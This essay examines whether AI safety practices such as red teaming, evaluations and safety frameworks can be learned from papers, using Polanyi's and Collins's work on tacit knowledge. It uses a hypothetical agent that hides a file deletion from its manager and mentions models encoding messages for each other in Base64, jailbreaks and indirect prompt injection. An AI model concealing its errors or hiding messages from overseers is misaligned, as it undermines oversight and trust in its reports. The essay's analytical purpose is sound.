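# Tacit Knowledge and the Spread of AI Safety Practice Through Publications

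## Safety practice, publications and know-how

In AI safety practice, companies that build large AI models routinely look for dangerous behaviour in them, measure it, and decide what to do about it. These companies publish papers on testing methods, "system cards" that summarise the tests they ran on a particular model, and policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Some other developers try to adopt the practice from these documents.

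Reading publications may not be enough to learn AI safety practice. Around 1970, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. They had good journal articles on it but could not make one work until they had spent time in a laboratory that already had one. If safety practice is learned the same way, publications spread less of it than one would expect from the number of papers.

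Whether a paper is enough to pass on a safety method matters most between the West and China. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the American share of 2024's notable AI models at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%. Seventeen Chinese companies made public safety pledges in December 2024. Developers on the two sides read each other's papers, but their staff rarely work side by side. This separation does little harm if papers are enough. If they are not, a team in Hangzhou may learn little more than a method's vocabulary from a San Francisco paper, and the same may happen in the other direction. That would strengthen the case for calls, visits and staff exchanges.

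### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately searching an AI system for harmful or unsafe behaviour before others find it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it would sometimes reply in an unintended imitation of the user's voice, which creates a fraud risk. OpenAI decided to limit the model to its preset voices, added safeguards, and built a test that detects when the model deviates from those voices.

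The paper also shows what a publication on red teaming usually contains. It describes the steps of a campaign: choosing testers to suit the open questions about the model, deciding whether they get a version with or without safeguards, writing their instructions, building the interface, and turning their findings into data and repeatable tests. OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompts and responses, the type of problem, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. For public disclosure, Ahmad and colleagues suggest a shorter list that leaves out those notes: the versions tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions.

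Researchers leave some information out of publications on purpose. A newly found way around a model's safeguards also shows people how to misuse the model, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend tight control of such information. So a gap in a red-teaming paper may have nothing to do with knowledge that is hard to put into words.

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of red teaming, or on how to assess it. Two companies that both report red teaming may therefore have done quite different things. Bengio and colleagues note that who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what a red team finds.

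### Evaluations

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Unlike a red team, which searches without knowing what it will find, an evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, so developers can repeat it on the next model and compare the results.

Developers often build evaluations out of red-teaming findings, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E 3. In open-ended testing, red-teamers had found that the system could produce images suited to misinformation and could be tricked into producing sexually explicit ones, among other weaknesses. OpenAI then had its language model GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. A GPT-4 classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it into something acceptable. Anyone at OpenAI could then rerun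 the test with little effort, even without the original testers' ingenuity.

A published evaluation usually describes the tasks and the scoring rule and gives a table of scores, but these can leave out a lot. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to an accuracy score on the "advanced-math" part of a version named MATH-500, as reported through the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A reader who ran all of MATH would be running a different test.

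Reuel and colleagues then checked about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic detail needed for a rerun was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same thing, the outside testers gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The sample covers AI evaluation generally, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests. Still, there is no obvious reason for developers to document safety tests much better, and the misuse problem gives them some reason to document them worse.

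*EvalCards* (2025), an earlier proposal for standard reporting, gives a more everyday example: a developer that advertises a "multilingual" model should list the languages it tested.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and settings to get a model to show its full ability in a test. It matters for safety because a poorly written prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. Evaluators read transcripts to find out whether a low score reflects a real inability or a broken tool.

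### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written policy that links risk thresholds to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Most are based on what Bengio and colleagues describe as if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological or chemical weapon, then the developer will tighten security around it, restrict who can use it and for what purposes, and monitor its use in real time.

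At the start of 2026, OpenAI's framework had two levels. A model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and required security controls and safeguards. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until its safeguards met the standard for that level. Twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025. A typical one names the risks it covers (commonly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research), defines the tiers, and describes the tests and the response for each. Companies revise these policies often, so the details go out of date quickly.

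Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means when the test results come in. In 2025 several developers applied their stricter safeguards because they *could not rule out* that a new model had crossed a threshold. The tiers do not specify how much doubt to tolerate, so the developers had to judge that themselves. Bengio and colleagues also report that outsiders can see little of how companies manage risk in practice, so readers of a policy seldom see how such decisions are made.

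### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has set out in words, formulas, diagrams or code so that a reader can use it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on by working together but have not written down or cannot write down. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and its first example is riding a bicycle.

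*Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) repeats a rule from Polanyi's earlier work for staying upright on a bicycle: for a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. That is, 1/r = g·tan θ / v², where r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the same lean requires a curve four times as tight. The rule is correct, but a child who memorises it will still fall off. Tsoukas gives two reasons. A rule helps only once the rider has absorbed it so well that they no longer pay attention to it, and this rule leaves out many other things a rider adjusts to.

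Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge includes recognising things as well as physical skills such as riding a bicycle. We can pick a friend out of a crowd by a face that we could not describe well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi also held that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless until a medical student has learned to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher. Recognition is probably a better comparison for safety work than cycling, because an experienced red teamer can read a transcript and feel that something is off, much as a doctor recognises a disease.

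Readers disagree about how literally to take "cannot tell". LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide to Polanyi's idea, distinguishes a weak reading, in which people can follow the rules of a skill without anyone stating them, from a strong one, in which nobody could state them. Polanyi seems to have wanted both. His account of apprenticeship leans towards the strong reading, since the pupil picks up rules that the master does not know he is following. But he also thought that science still relies on the expert's trained eye only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement.

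In AI safety, some of the gap between paper and practice consists of simple omissions, such as a missing temperature setting, which can be fixed by adding one number. The DALL·E 3 work partly solved a harder case by turning testers' hunches into a measurement. Better papers will close most of the gap if most of it can be written down in these ways, but not if much of it resembles the doctor's eye. Tsoukas takes the stricter view that tacit knowledge can be displayed in what people do but never converted into text. Collins later divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten, which makes the disagreement easier to discuss.

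### Five channels

A safety practice can spread from one developer to another in at least five ways, which differ in how much knowledge they convey. For example, a second developer might want to adopt OpenAI's test for voice imitation.

1. **A paper.** The newcomers learn that the problem exists, roughly how OpenAI tested for it, and what OpenAI counted as a pass. Much of the value may already lie in the first item, since a team that has never heard of the failure is unlikely to look for it.
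2. **A paper with artefacts**, meaning whatever the authors release alongside it: code, data, prompts, model weights, run logs. Now the newcomers can run the same recordings through the same scoring program and see where their numbers part company with the published ones.
3. **Two-way remote exchange**, by call or message. They can ask why the test flags a voice that sounds fine to them. This also helps with details that the authors never thought worth mentioning, provided that somebody asks the right question.
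4. **A visit.** The visitors no longer need the right question. They can see that the testers listen to borderline recordings in pairs, say, or throw out the first few minutes of every session.
5. **A move or secondment of staff.** Someone who has done the work for a year joins the other team and does it there, on that team's model, and corrects colleagues as they go wrong.

From here on, "direct contact" means two-way exchange between practitioners, whether remotely or through visits, moves or secondments. A paper does not count as direct contact, even if many artefacts come with it.

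This order is rough. A complete set of run logs could well teach more than a stiff half-hour call between strangers with lawyers listening. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today, 2021) is an interview about scientific conferences moving online during the pandemic. In it, Collins says remote meetings work reasonably well as long as the people already know each other, because science depends on trust that grows in small groups meeting face to face. He acknowledges that his evidence came from small surveys. If he is right, remote exchange works least well for teams that have never met, as is the case for most Western and Chinese safety teams.

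### Copying a technique, a result or a judgment

"Adopting a practice" can mean several things, and papers may serve well for some of them and badly for others.

A developer has copied a technique when it can carry out the procedure, which for red teaming means recruiting testers, giving them the right version of the model and recording what they find. Some techniques can also be built into software. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. In a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the target model will read, its attacks succeeded more often than those written by human red teamers. The paper cautions that this does not make the model better than humans in general. Even so, a developer who obtained such a tool could mount strong attacks of that kind without any skilled attackers on staff.

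Copying a result means getting the same number from the same test on the same model. This kind of copying is the easiest to check and the most directly affected by unreported settings. A failed attempt is weak evidence about anyone's skill until both sides have compared their prompts and temperatures.

Copying the judgment behind a practice means learning to make the choices its originators would make in cases the paper does not cover. When red teamers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI chose to evaluate whether one model could encode a message for another to decode. Anyone can now copy those evaluations, but it is harder to copy the judgment that this oddity, among all those in the testers' notes, deserved a follow-up. A team could therefore reproduce every published score without knowing what to test on its own next model.

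Judgment is also the hardest of the three to check, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with. Bengio and colleagues point out that the level of risk people find acceptable may vary between regions. If a Chinese developer reads the same test results as an American one and reaches a different decision about release, it may have missed something the American developer knows, or it may weigh the risk differently, which more contact between the two would not necessarily change.

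## The argument that tacit knowledge makes contact necessary

A developer that adopts a safety practice from a paper will lack some of what the original team knows. Whether its staff have to talk to that team depends on why that knowledge isn't in the paper.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, sorted the reasons knowledge goes unwritten into five kinds while studying why Western physicists needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement. He counts all five as tacit, including those where scientists could write the knowledge down but have not.

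### The five kinds, and the later three

Suppose a developer publishes a test of whether an AI agent admits its mistakes. The agent has to tidy a company's shared files, and one of the commands it needs wipes a folder without warning. The agent then writes a report to its manager, and a second model marks the report "disclosed" or "concealed". The paper describes the set-up, includes two sample tasks and the scoring instructions, and reports that the agent concealed the loss in 12% of runs. Another developer rebuilds the test from the paper, runs it on the same model, and gets 40%.

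Collins uses the term *concealed knowledge* for tricks of the trade that experts keep to themselves or that journals have no room to print. Here the authors might have kept most of their tasks private so that nobody trains a model on them, and cut a page about the tasks they threw out because the agent misunderstood them. Collins thinks this kind has little philosophical interest because it results from logistics or secrecy. The remaining kinds would arise even if the authors hid nothing and had unlimited space.

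In *mismatched salience*, the expert does not realise that a detail needs saying, and the learner does not know to ask about it. A new and difficult experiment has indefinitely many variables that could matter, and the two attend to different ones. The team that built the office test, say, always checks in the transcript that the agent noticed the missing folder before asking whether it hid the loss. They leave this check out of the paper because it seems obvious to them. The copiers skip it and count every agent that noticed nothing as a liar, which accounts for most of their 40%.

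*Ostensive knowledge* is what someone can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting another person feel a thing, when words, diagrams and photographs fail. The score depends on whether the report "clearly" admits the loss, and it is hard to say whether "some older files may need restoring from backup" qualifies. After going through dozens of such cases together, the authors now agree on which reports count as clear, though they can't define the term.

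*Unrecognised knowledge* is a way of doing things that matters although the expert doesn't know it does. A visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing that it matters. Collins (2000), in a working-paper version of the same article, gives the example of Stradivarius, who passed on to apprentices a varnish whose importance people had only just recognised three centuries later. The researchers who built the office test might happen to write their tasks in the hurried style of real office email, typos included, while the copiers write tidy ones. The copiers' agent would then take the tasks for an exercise and behave a little better than it otherwise would, which would lower the copiers' figure and hide part of the scoring error.

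The last kind, *uncognised or uncognisable knowledge*, covers things people do without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. They acquire these abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. It has two names because reductionists expect the physics and chemistry of the body and brain to explain all such abilities one day, while others hold that language is irreducibly social and that no study of the brain will capture it. In the office test, this is the ability to hear that a sentence is evasive at all. Fluent readers on the copying team already have it. Collins found that the sapphire physicists passed on nothing of this kind, because both groups already spoke the same broad "language of science". He expects such differences to show only between very different scientific world views. Two AI laboratories whose staff learned from the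 same machine-learning papers are surely as close as the two groups of physicists were. But how frank a report to a manager should be depends on manners as well as science, and a team in Hangzhou and a team in San Francisco could hear the same sentence differently.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds instead. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a short notice of Collins's book, lists them as somatic, relational and collective, and quotes his complaint that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". Somatic tacit knowledge stays unwritten because it lies in the body, relational because of how people deal with each other, and collective because it lies in a community's shared judgment.

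The two schemes do not match exactly, so any mapping between them is an inference. Concealed knowledge and mismatched salience look relational, since candid people who asked each other the right questions would have neither problem. Most ostensive knowledge is probably relational too, though a surgeon's feel for tissue would be somatic. Unrecognised knowledge could be of any type until somebody recognises it. Some uncognised abilities are somatic, such as balancing on a bicycle, and others are collective, such as knowing what counts as a polite evasion. Safety testing requires little bodily skill beyond typing, so a visit to a safety team would mostly convey relational knowledge, which people could in principle write down. It would perhaps also convey some collective knowledge, which Collins thinks people could not write down.

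### The four premises

The case for direct contact runs as follows.

1. Safety practice includes know-how that nobody has written down.
2. Papers do not carry that know-how.
3. Readers cannot recover it by trial and error at a cost they would accept.
4. No other channel carries it, such as released code, run logs or a packaged tool.

Therefore a developer that wants the whole practice needs direct contact with people who already have it.

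The conclusion follows if "know-how" means the same thing throughout, but its meaning can easily shift. If it covers everything that authors *have not* written down, the first two premises are plainly true, but the claim about other channels is plainly false, because the authors could publish their missing check and their disputed reports. If it covers only what authors *cannot* write down, other channels look much less promising, but someone then has to show that safety practice includes know-how of this kind and that a second developer lacks it.

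People often confuse the claim that contact is necessary with the weaker claim that it saves time. When a laboratory fails for years and then succeeds after a visit, the facts fit both claims, because nobody knows whether the laboratory would have succeeded without the visit, given a few more years. Collins allows that a team can repeat a difficult measurement by inventing a new method or reinventing the old one, and he mentions an Australian group that briefly reported repeating the sapphire result independently. So contact is not always necessary, even for the kind of measurement Collins studied.

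A more defensible version of the argument is that, without contact, a team will not learn a practice in time for it to be useful. This version fits AI well because developers replace their models within months, so a team that needs a year and a half to work out another team's test will finish when few people still use the model it was meant for. The distinction also matters for policy. Someone weighing the security risks of exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories should compare them with the months saved if contact is only faster, and with the loss of the practice altogether if contact is necessary.

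There is a quick argument that safety practice must include unwritten know-how. In *The TEA Set*, a study of laser builders, Collins (1974) holds that all knowledge, however pure, consists partly of tacit rules. Someone solving an equation knows that *x* means the same in chalk as in print and on Tuesday as on Monday, but that it may mean something else in the next equation. Anyone who tried to list all such rules would end up listing every past use of *x*, and the list still wouldn't show how to use it next time.

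That does not show that contact is necessary. Everyone who has learned algebra knows how to use *x*, so mathematicians don't need to visit each other to learn it. The first premise matters only for know-how that a paper's authors have and its readers lack. Showing that such know-how exists requires observing actual teams, because general philosophy cannot establish it.

### Unwritten, or too costly to write

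Concealed knowledge could be put into words, but its holder chooses not to share it. Collins remarks that a laboratory visit brings such knowledge to light, which may well be true for physicists who let colleagues stand at the bench but is less likely to be true for companies. A developer that withholds attack prompts because they would help people misuse its model, as Ahmad and colleagues advise, has the same reason to withhold them on a call. Direct contact would then convey the knowledge only if it came with more confidentiality than a publication, for instance under a contract. In that case the second developer needs permission, which more conversation will not provide.

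Economists have asked how much of the rest is unwritten only because writing it down is not worth the effort. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues that whether people write something down depends on "the perceived costs and benefits". As Kimble describes it in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, their scheme depends on whether a group has a *codebook*, an authorised dictionary for decoding what others have written. They sort knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what nobody could articulate.

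Cowan and colleagues' sharpest point is that a group that seems to have no codebook sometimes does have one, which its members know so well that they never open it. A visitor then mistakes their fluency for knowledge that can't be written down. Cowan and colleagues think that many studies showing the crucial role of tacit knowledge made this mistake. For example, a red team might have compiled a long file of attack types two years ago and have known it by heart ever since. An observer who spent a week with the team would attribute its skill to instinct, even though the team could have sent the file instead of hosting a visit.

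Other groups have no codebook, often because their members agree and have had no reason to write one. Groups put rules in writing when disputes arise. If there is an authority to settle the dispute, it can issue a codebook. Otherwise, people tend to follow gurus. Red teaming looks closer to the guru stage, since the field has no consensus on its scope or structure. The scorers of the invented office test never wrote down where "clearly" begins because they never disagreed about it. If a new colleague had disputed their scores, they might have written detailed instructions.

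Writing knowledge down still has drawbacks. Someone has to develop a framework and a vocabulary before anyone can write the codebook, which takes more work when people disagree, and someone then has to maintain it. Kimble notes that maintenance is hardest for a new activity whose contents have not settled, and that trying to codify a community's shifting private language means "chasing a moving target". Safety testing fits that description, since each new model can make last year's tests too easy. Another drawback is commercial, because rivals can copy what a firm has written down. Developers may not mind if rivals copy a test for dishonesty, but they will mind more about elicitation, because the techniques that bring out a model's full ability in a test also make for a better product.

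Two objections may limit how far this counts against the premise that papers do not carry know-how. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, object that the discussion has to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how), and that people can seldom write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of it. Kimble adds that, if Polanyi is right about how people use rules, nobody can separate written from unwritten knowledge and price each on its own. A codebook may also need another codebook to explain it, and so on without end.

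The most telling weakness in Cowan and colleagues' argument is that they openly set aside knowledge that nobody could articulate as "not very interesting". That is sensible for an economist deciding what to write down. But the strong claim that contact is necessary can rest only on such knowledge, so they have narrowed the claim without refuting it.

Mismatched salience is also a problem. Authors cannot judge whether a detail is worth writing down if they do not realise it might matter, and they cannot write down everything, because the list of possibly relevant details is endless. They need a reader who tries the method, gets 40%, and writes to ask why. Contact here does something that a larger publication budget would not, but it takes only one email and a reply rather than a secondment.

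### Turner's doubt about sharing

Stephen Turner raises the more radical objection that nothing tacit may pass from one person to another, even when they work side by side. Turner had set out to contribute to Polanyi's tradition before turning against it. *The Social Theory of Practices* (Turner, 1994) asks whether "shared" practices are real things or merely figures of speech, and *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (Turner, 2013) restates the case.

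To say that people share a practice is to say that they have the same thing in their heads. The usual argument for this is that they do something together, such as communicate, that they could not do without a common framework, so they must have one. Turner grants that something unwritten is at work in each of them but sees no reason to think it is the same thing. For it to be the same, people would need a way to copy it from one head to another with far fewer errors than ordinary speech, and such a mechanism would be "little short of magical". Training cannot do this, because a trainer sees and corrects only the learner's performance. Two people can therefore end up performing alike from quite different habits.

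Other theorists think this demands too much. Theodore Schatzki, as Turner reports, replied that people in a practice do not need to share everything, so long as their activities hang together. Joseph Rouse denied that a practice is a cause in people's heads and treated it as a matter of what counts as correct. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (Gulick, 1998) calls Turner's alternative "needlessly atomistic" because its explanation rests entirely on individual habits.

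None of this contradicts what sociologists saw in laboratories, where people failed before the visit and succeeded after it, whether or not they had acquired any tacit knowledge. But Turner's argument suggests more simply that the visitor helps by correcting mistakes. Someone copying the method marks a report "disclosed", the visitor says it should be "concealed", and after enough corrections the two agree.

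If correction is what matters, copiers can get it without a visitor. If the office test came with 500 reports and their verdicts, copiers could score the reports themselves and compare. Much of what safety testers point at is text, which is easier to share than the bench skills that Collins studied. This weakens the premise that only contact can pass on the know-how, at least for ostensive knowledge. But Turner's argument that agreement on past cases does not guarantee agreement on the next one applies to contact too. Copiers who match the published verdicts on all 500 reports may still disagree with the authors about a report unlike any of them, and so may copiers who spent a month sitting next to the authors.

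### How a skill becomes routine

Collins does not think tacit skills stay tacit, and he describes four ways in which difficult procedures become routine. First, people meet, and what was not obvious becomes obvious. Second, science advances, and experts recognise what they had been doing without noticing, so they can pass it on without personal contact. Third, the skill stays unwritten, but contact spreads it until most of the community has it. Fourth, somebody builds the know-how into a device, which Collins calls a "turnkey" method, and users no longer need the skill.

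Two of these work through meetings, while the advance of understanding and the turnkey device can reach people who have never met. So on Collins's own account, the premise that know-how spreads only through contact can be true of a young procedure and false of the same procedure ten years later. Safety testers have already started on the turnkey route with shared platforms for running evaluations, and unlike physicists, they can send a copy of their apparatus as a file.

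An object can even spread a practice by itself. Turner gives the example of horse riding among American Indians, which was certainly skilled but may have owed little or nothing to European traditions of horsemanship. In the same way, a developer that downloads an evaluation may work out its own competent way of using it, quite different from the authors'. Whether that counts as adopting the practice depends on the purpose. It would not count for a regulator who wants comparable scores from two companies, but it might be enough for someone who only wants both companies to look for dishonesty.

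A drawback of packaging is that a user can run the office test, including its noticing check and scoring file, and get 12% without ever learning why the check is there. When the next generation of agents hides its mistakes in some other way, that user will have a working tool but won't know how to change it.

Trial and error, which the third premise rules out as too expensive, depends partly on confidence. Someone who cannot reproduce a result can give up, run more experiments, arrange a visit, or announce that the result does not hold. The more certain they are that the result is genuine, the longer they will keep trying. One physicist told Collins that building helium–neon lasers for staff projects took so much patience that nobody would believe such a laser could work without already knowing it: "Once you know it will go you can do it." A paper can supply that confidence if readers trust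 its authors. Laboratories that have never dealt with each other, and whose governments are rivals, may not have that trust. The copiers who got 40% could easily decide that the published 12% was wishful and give up.

### The experimenters' regress

Someone who copies a laser can at least tell whether the copy works, which gave Collins a ready test of whether the laser builders he studied had learned the technique. In a later passage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins remarks that the laser could vaporise concrete and that nobody ever doubted when one was working.

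Without a test like that, people can argue in a circle. They judge whether an experiment was done properly by checking whether it gave the right result, but when the right result is in dispute, they can learn it only from a properly done experiment. Collins calls this the *experimenters' regress*, and it was apparent in the early days of gravitational-wave detection.

Red teaming has the same problem, but only when a team finds nothing. The team may be weak or the model may be safe, and an outsider can't easily tell which. A team that gets a model to produce instructions for a weapon has clearly succeeded, just as a laser that burns a hole in concrete clearly works.

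How much a developer learns from a red team that finds nothing depends on the team's skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a certain flaw, and the red team finds nothing. If *d* is the chance that the team would have found the flaw if it was there, the chance that the model has the flaw is now (1 − d)/(2 − d). That is about 9% for a strong team with d = 0.9, but about 44% for a weak team with d = 0.2, so the developer learns almost nothing from the weak team. A team that learned red teaming from a paper does not know its own *d*, so it cannot tell how much its result should reassure the developer.

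Errors in the sapphire measurement were similarly lopsided. They almost always made the reading too low, so a high reading could largely be trusted. The physicists wanted a high reading, so they kept working when they got a disappointing one. But a developer hoping to release a model wants its red team to find nothing, so it stops when it should be suspicious. Physicists have done this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement on the electron once their value agreed with their theory, and later repetitions settled on a different value.

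Allan Franklin, a co-author of that entry, thinks Collins makes too much of the regress. Experimenters can check an instrument without already knowing the answer to their question, above all by calibration, which tests whether the instrument reproduces a known result. For example, they can test a new spectrometer, which splits light into its component colours, on hydrogen, whose pattern of lines every physicist knows. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) reports that Franklin regards calibration as a reasonable way to validate results, while Collins holds that it cannot do so alone and that people end the regress through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

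Safety teams can calibrate too. A developer could train a known flaw into a copy of its model, give the copy to the red team without explanation, and count how often the team finds the flaw. This would give an estimate of *d* without anyone having to meet a paper's authors.

A planted flaw may not resemble a natural one. This problem arose in gravitational-wave physics, where Joseph Weber, whose claims of detection others disputed, suggested that real pulses were longer than people expected and that his method of analysis was better at catching them. A detector that did well on the expected kind of pulse might therefore still miss real ones. Franklin answers that this episode was not typical, because in most experiments the test signal is clearly a fair stand-in for the real one. That seems right for physics, but red teaming may be closer to Weber's case. Red teams exist largely to find failures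 that nobody has thought of, and nobody can plant those in a test. Calibration can show that a team is good at finding known kinds of problems, but it is much weaker evidence that the team will find new ones.

The design of a test can also prevent it from detecting something. The physicists behind one search for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, first built their apparatus to record only events that produced a high-energy muon, a kind of particle. Neutral currents do not produce one, so the apparatus would have missed them all. The physicists changed the design only after others convinced them that the search was theoretically important. Similarly, a red team told to try single questions in English would miss a flaw that shows up over a long conversation in Mandarin.

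Contact can build trust. The British physicists who eventually repeated the sapphire result came to believe in it after a few days in the Russian laboratory, before anyone had shown them a high reading. A developer whose staff had watched another company's red team at work might reasonably give more weight to that team's report that it found no problems. This trust determines whom people believe, but it can be misplaced.

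Contact can also make teams less independent. We have more reason to believe in a structure seen through a microscope when different kinds of microscope show it, each with its own sources of error. Two red teams that work in different ways and both find nothing are reassuring for a similar reason. If one team learned from the other, it probably also picked up the other's unrecognised habits and blind spots, so its agreement adds less. Developers who want a second opinion on a model therefore have some reason to limit contact with the second team, even while they help it with the basics.

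### Reporting how hard it was

Collins proposes a modest remedy that involves no contact. He suggests that authors report how long they took and how many attempts they needed to first succeed, and how many attempts they still need now that they know how. Collins calls this a "second order measure of skill", an idea from earlier work with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. Readers learn from it how difficult the skill is, but they don't acquire the skill.

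The sample wording describes a team that took about 17 months and 165 runs of around a day each to get its first result. It now needs around seven two-hour runs (range 1 to 13) for a new sample. Collins offers these numbers only as an example of such a note, not as a record of the sapphire work.

This helps because people who underestimate a task give up too early. Someone who believed that riding a bicycle takes a minute to learn would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles do not work. The second figure, for how hard the procedure remains, distinguishes skills that become easy, like cycling, from skills that stay hard, like golf. The British physicists said they mostly learned patience from their Russian visitor, and a sentence in a paper might have given them some of it.

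A safety team could similarly report that its testers spent 60 hours and 900 attempts before the first successful attack, and about 20 attempts on each later one. (These figures are invented too.) Another team that had found nothing after ten hours would then know it was too early to conclude that no attack works. Evaluators could report how many versions of the scoring instructions they tried before two people agreed, and how many tasks they discarded and why. Anyone who read that the office test's designers had discarded runs in which the agent never noticed the missing folder would have learned about the check immediately. Safety teams could do all this more easily than physicists, since their software can log every attempt.

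Readers would need to interpret the numbers carefully, because sixty hours of a veteran's time is not equivalent to sixty hours of a beginner's, and a flaw that took 900 attempts to find in one model might take nine in another, or not exist. Reporting effort is also unpopular, since by the conventions of scientific writing it looks like weakness. Companies may be tempted to report only the effort behind the first successful attack, because a long struggle makes a model look safe. That figure would be accurate but misleading if each later attack took only 20 attempts, since little protection would be left once people knew the trick.

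## Field studies of laboratories copying a device or measurement

To find out whether a paper's readers lack something its authors know, somebody has to watch people try to copy the work. Sociologists have done this mainly with physicists. Two studies by Collins, one of a laser and one of a measurement on sapphire crystals, are the main evidence people cite when they argue that papers alone are not enough.

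### The TEA laser

A gas laser gets its energy from an electric current running through the gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from these lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the current tends to collapse into a single spark, or arc, instead of spreading evenly. Collins describes how a Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, solved this problem. It used pulses of current too short for an arc to form and ran them across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The device was called a transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, soon shortened to TEA laser.

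Origin first ran the laser early in 1968, but the design stayed secret until 1970. At that point nobody else had got a gas laser to work at pressures above about half an atmosphere. The device was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler of its two main versions could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, about 18 months after the first news of the laser, Collins looked for British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each laboratory he visited for the names of others and found seven: a government defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, another government laboratory, and five university departments.

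This way of searching can miss people who work alone, and a laboratory that had quietly built the laser from a journal article would have proved Collins wrong. He therefore sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through applications for research grants, and searched for articles that cited the original papers. These checks found three, four and one laboratories, all already on his list. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the list was complete. If the checks were independent, and each was as likely to find an unknown laboratory as one of the seven known ones, all three would have missed an unknown laboratory about 21% of the time (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7).

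Collins interviewed members of each laboratory, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. He counted a laboratory as having learned the technique once its laser worked.

### What the written sources left out

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried.

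In the Physics Today interview, Collins gives an example of what they were missing. The laser stores its charge in a large, heavy capacitor and releases it through a lead to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead long. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

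The length matters because every wire has some inductance, which opposes changes in current. At voltage V and inductance L, the current can rise no faster than V/L, so a lead with five times the inductance makes the current rise a fifth as fast. A slow pulse gives an arc time to form. The circuit diagram correctly showed how the parts were connected, but circuit diagrams don't show how far apart the parts are.

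Collins told this story some fifty years after the events. His 1974 article has a similar story about a transformer, in which a scientist at Origin needed long experience to see that another laboratory's laser worked because of the transformer's inductance, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. In both cases the know-how was easy to write down once somebody had noticed it, as with the instruction "keep the lead short", which would fit in any article.

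Releasing code with a paper can pass on details that a written description would miss. The physicists could publish only what they thought to describe about their lasers, but a team that releases the code of an evaluation also releases its equivalent of the lead length, whether or not anyone on the team has noticed that it matters.

The second example concerns unnecessary precision. One version of the laser needed electrodes with a specially curved surface. A source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Yet the laser worked well at another British laboratory, which had filed the shapes roughly by hand from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

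The equations were fully explicit, but neither the laboratory that invented the design nor the people who received the equations knew how much of the accuracy they could ignore. Contact with the source therefore also gave the recipients the false belief that all of the accuracy was necessary. Contact with a third laboratory that had been less careful would have helped, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A developer copying a safety test could waste time in the same way, for example by reproducing the exact layout of a simulated office when only the wording of the manager's email affects the result.

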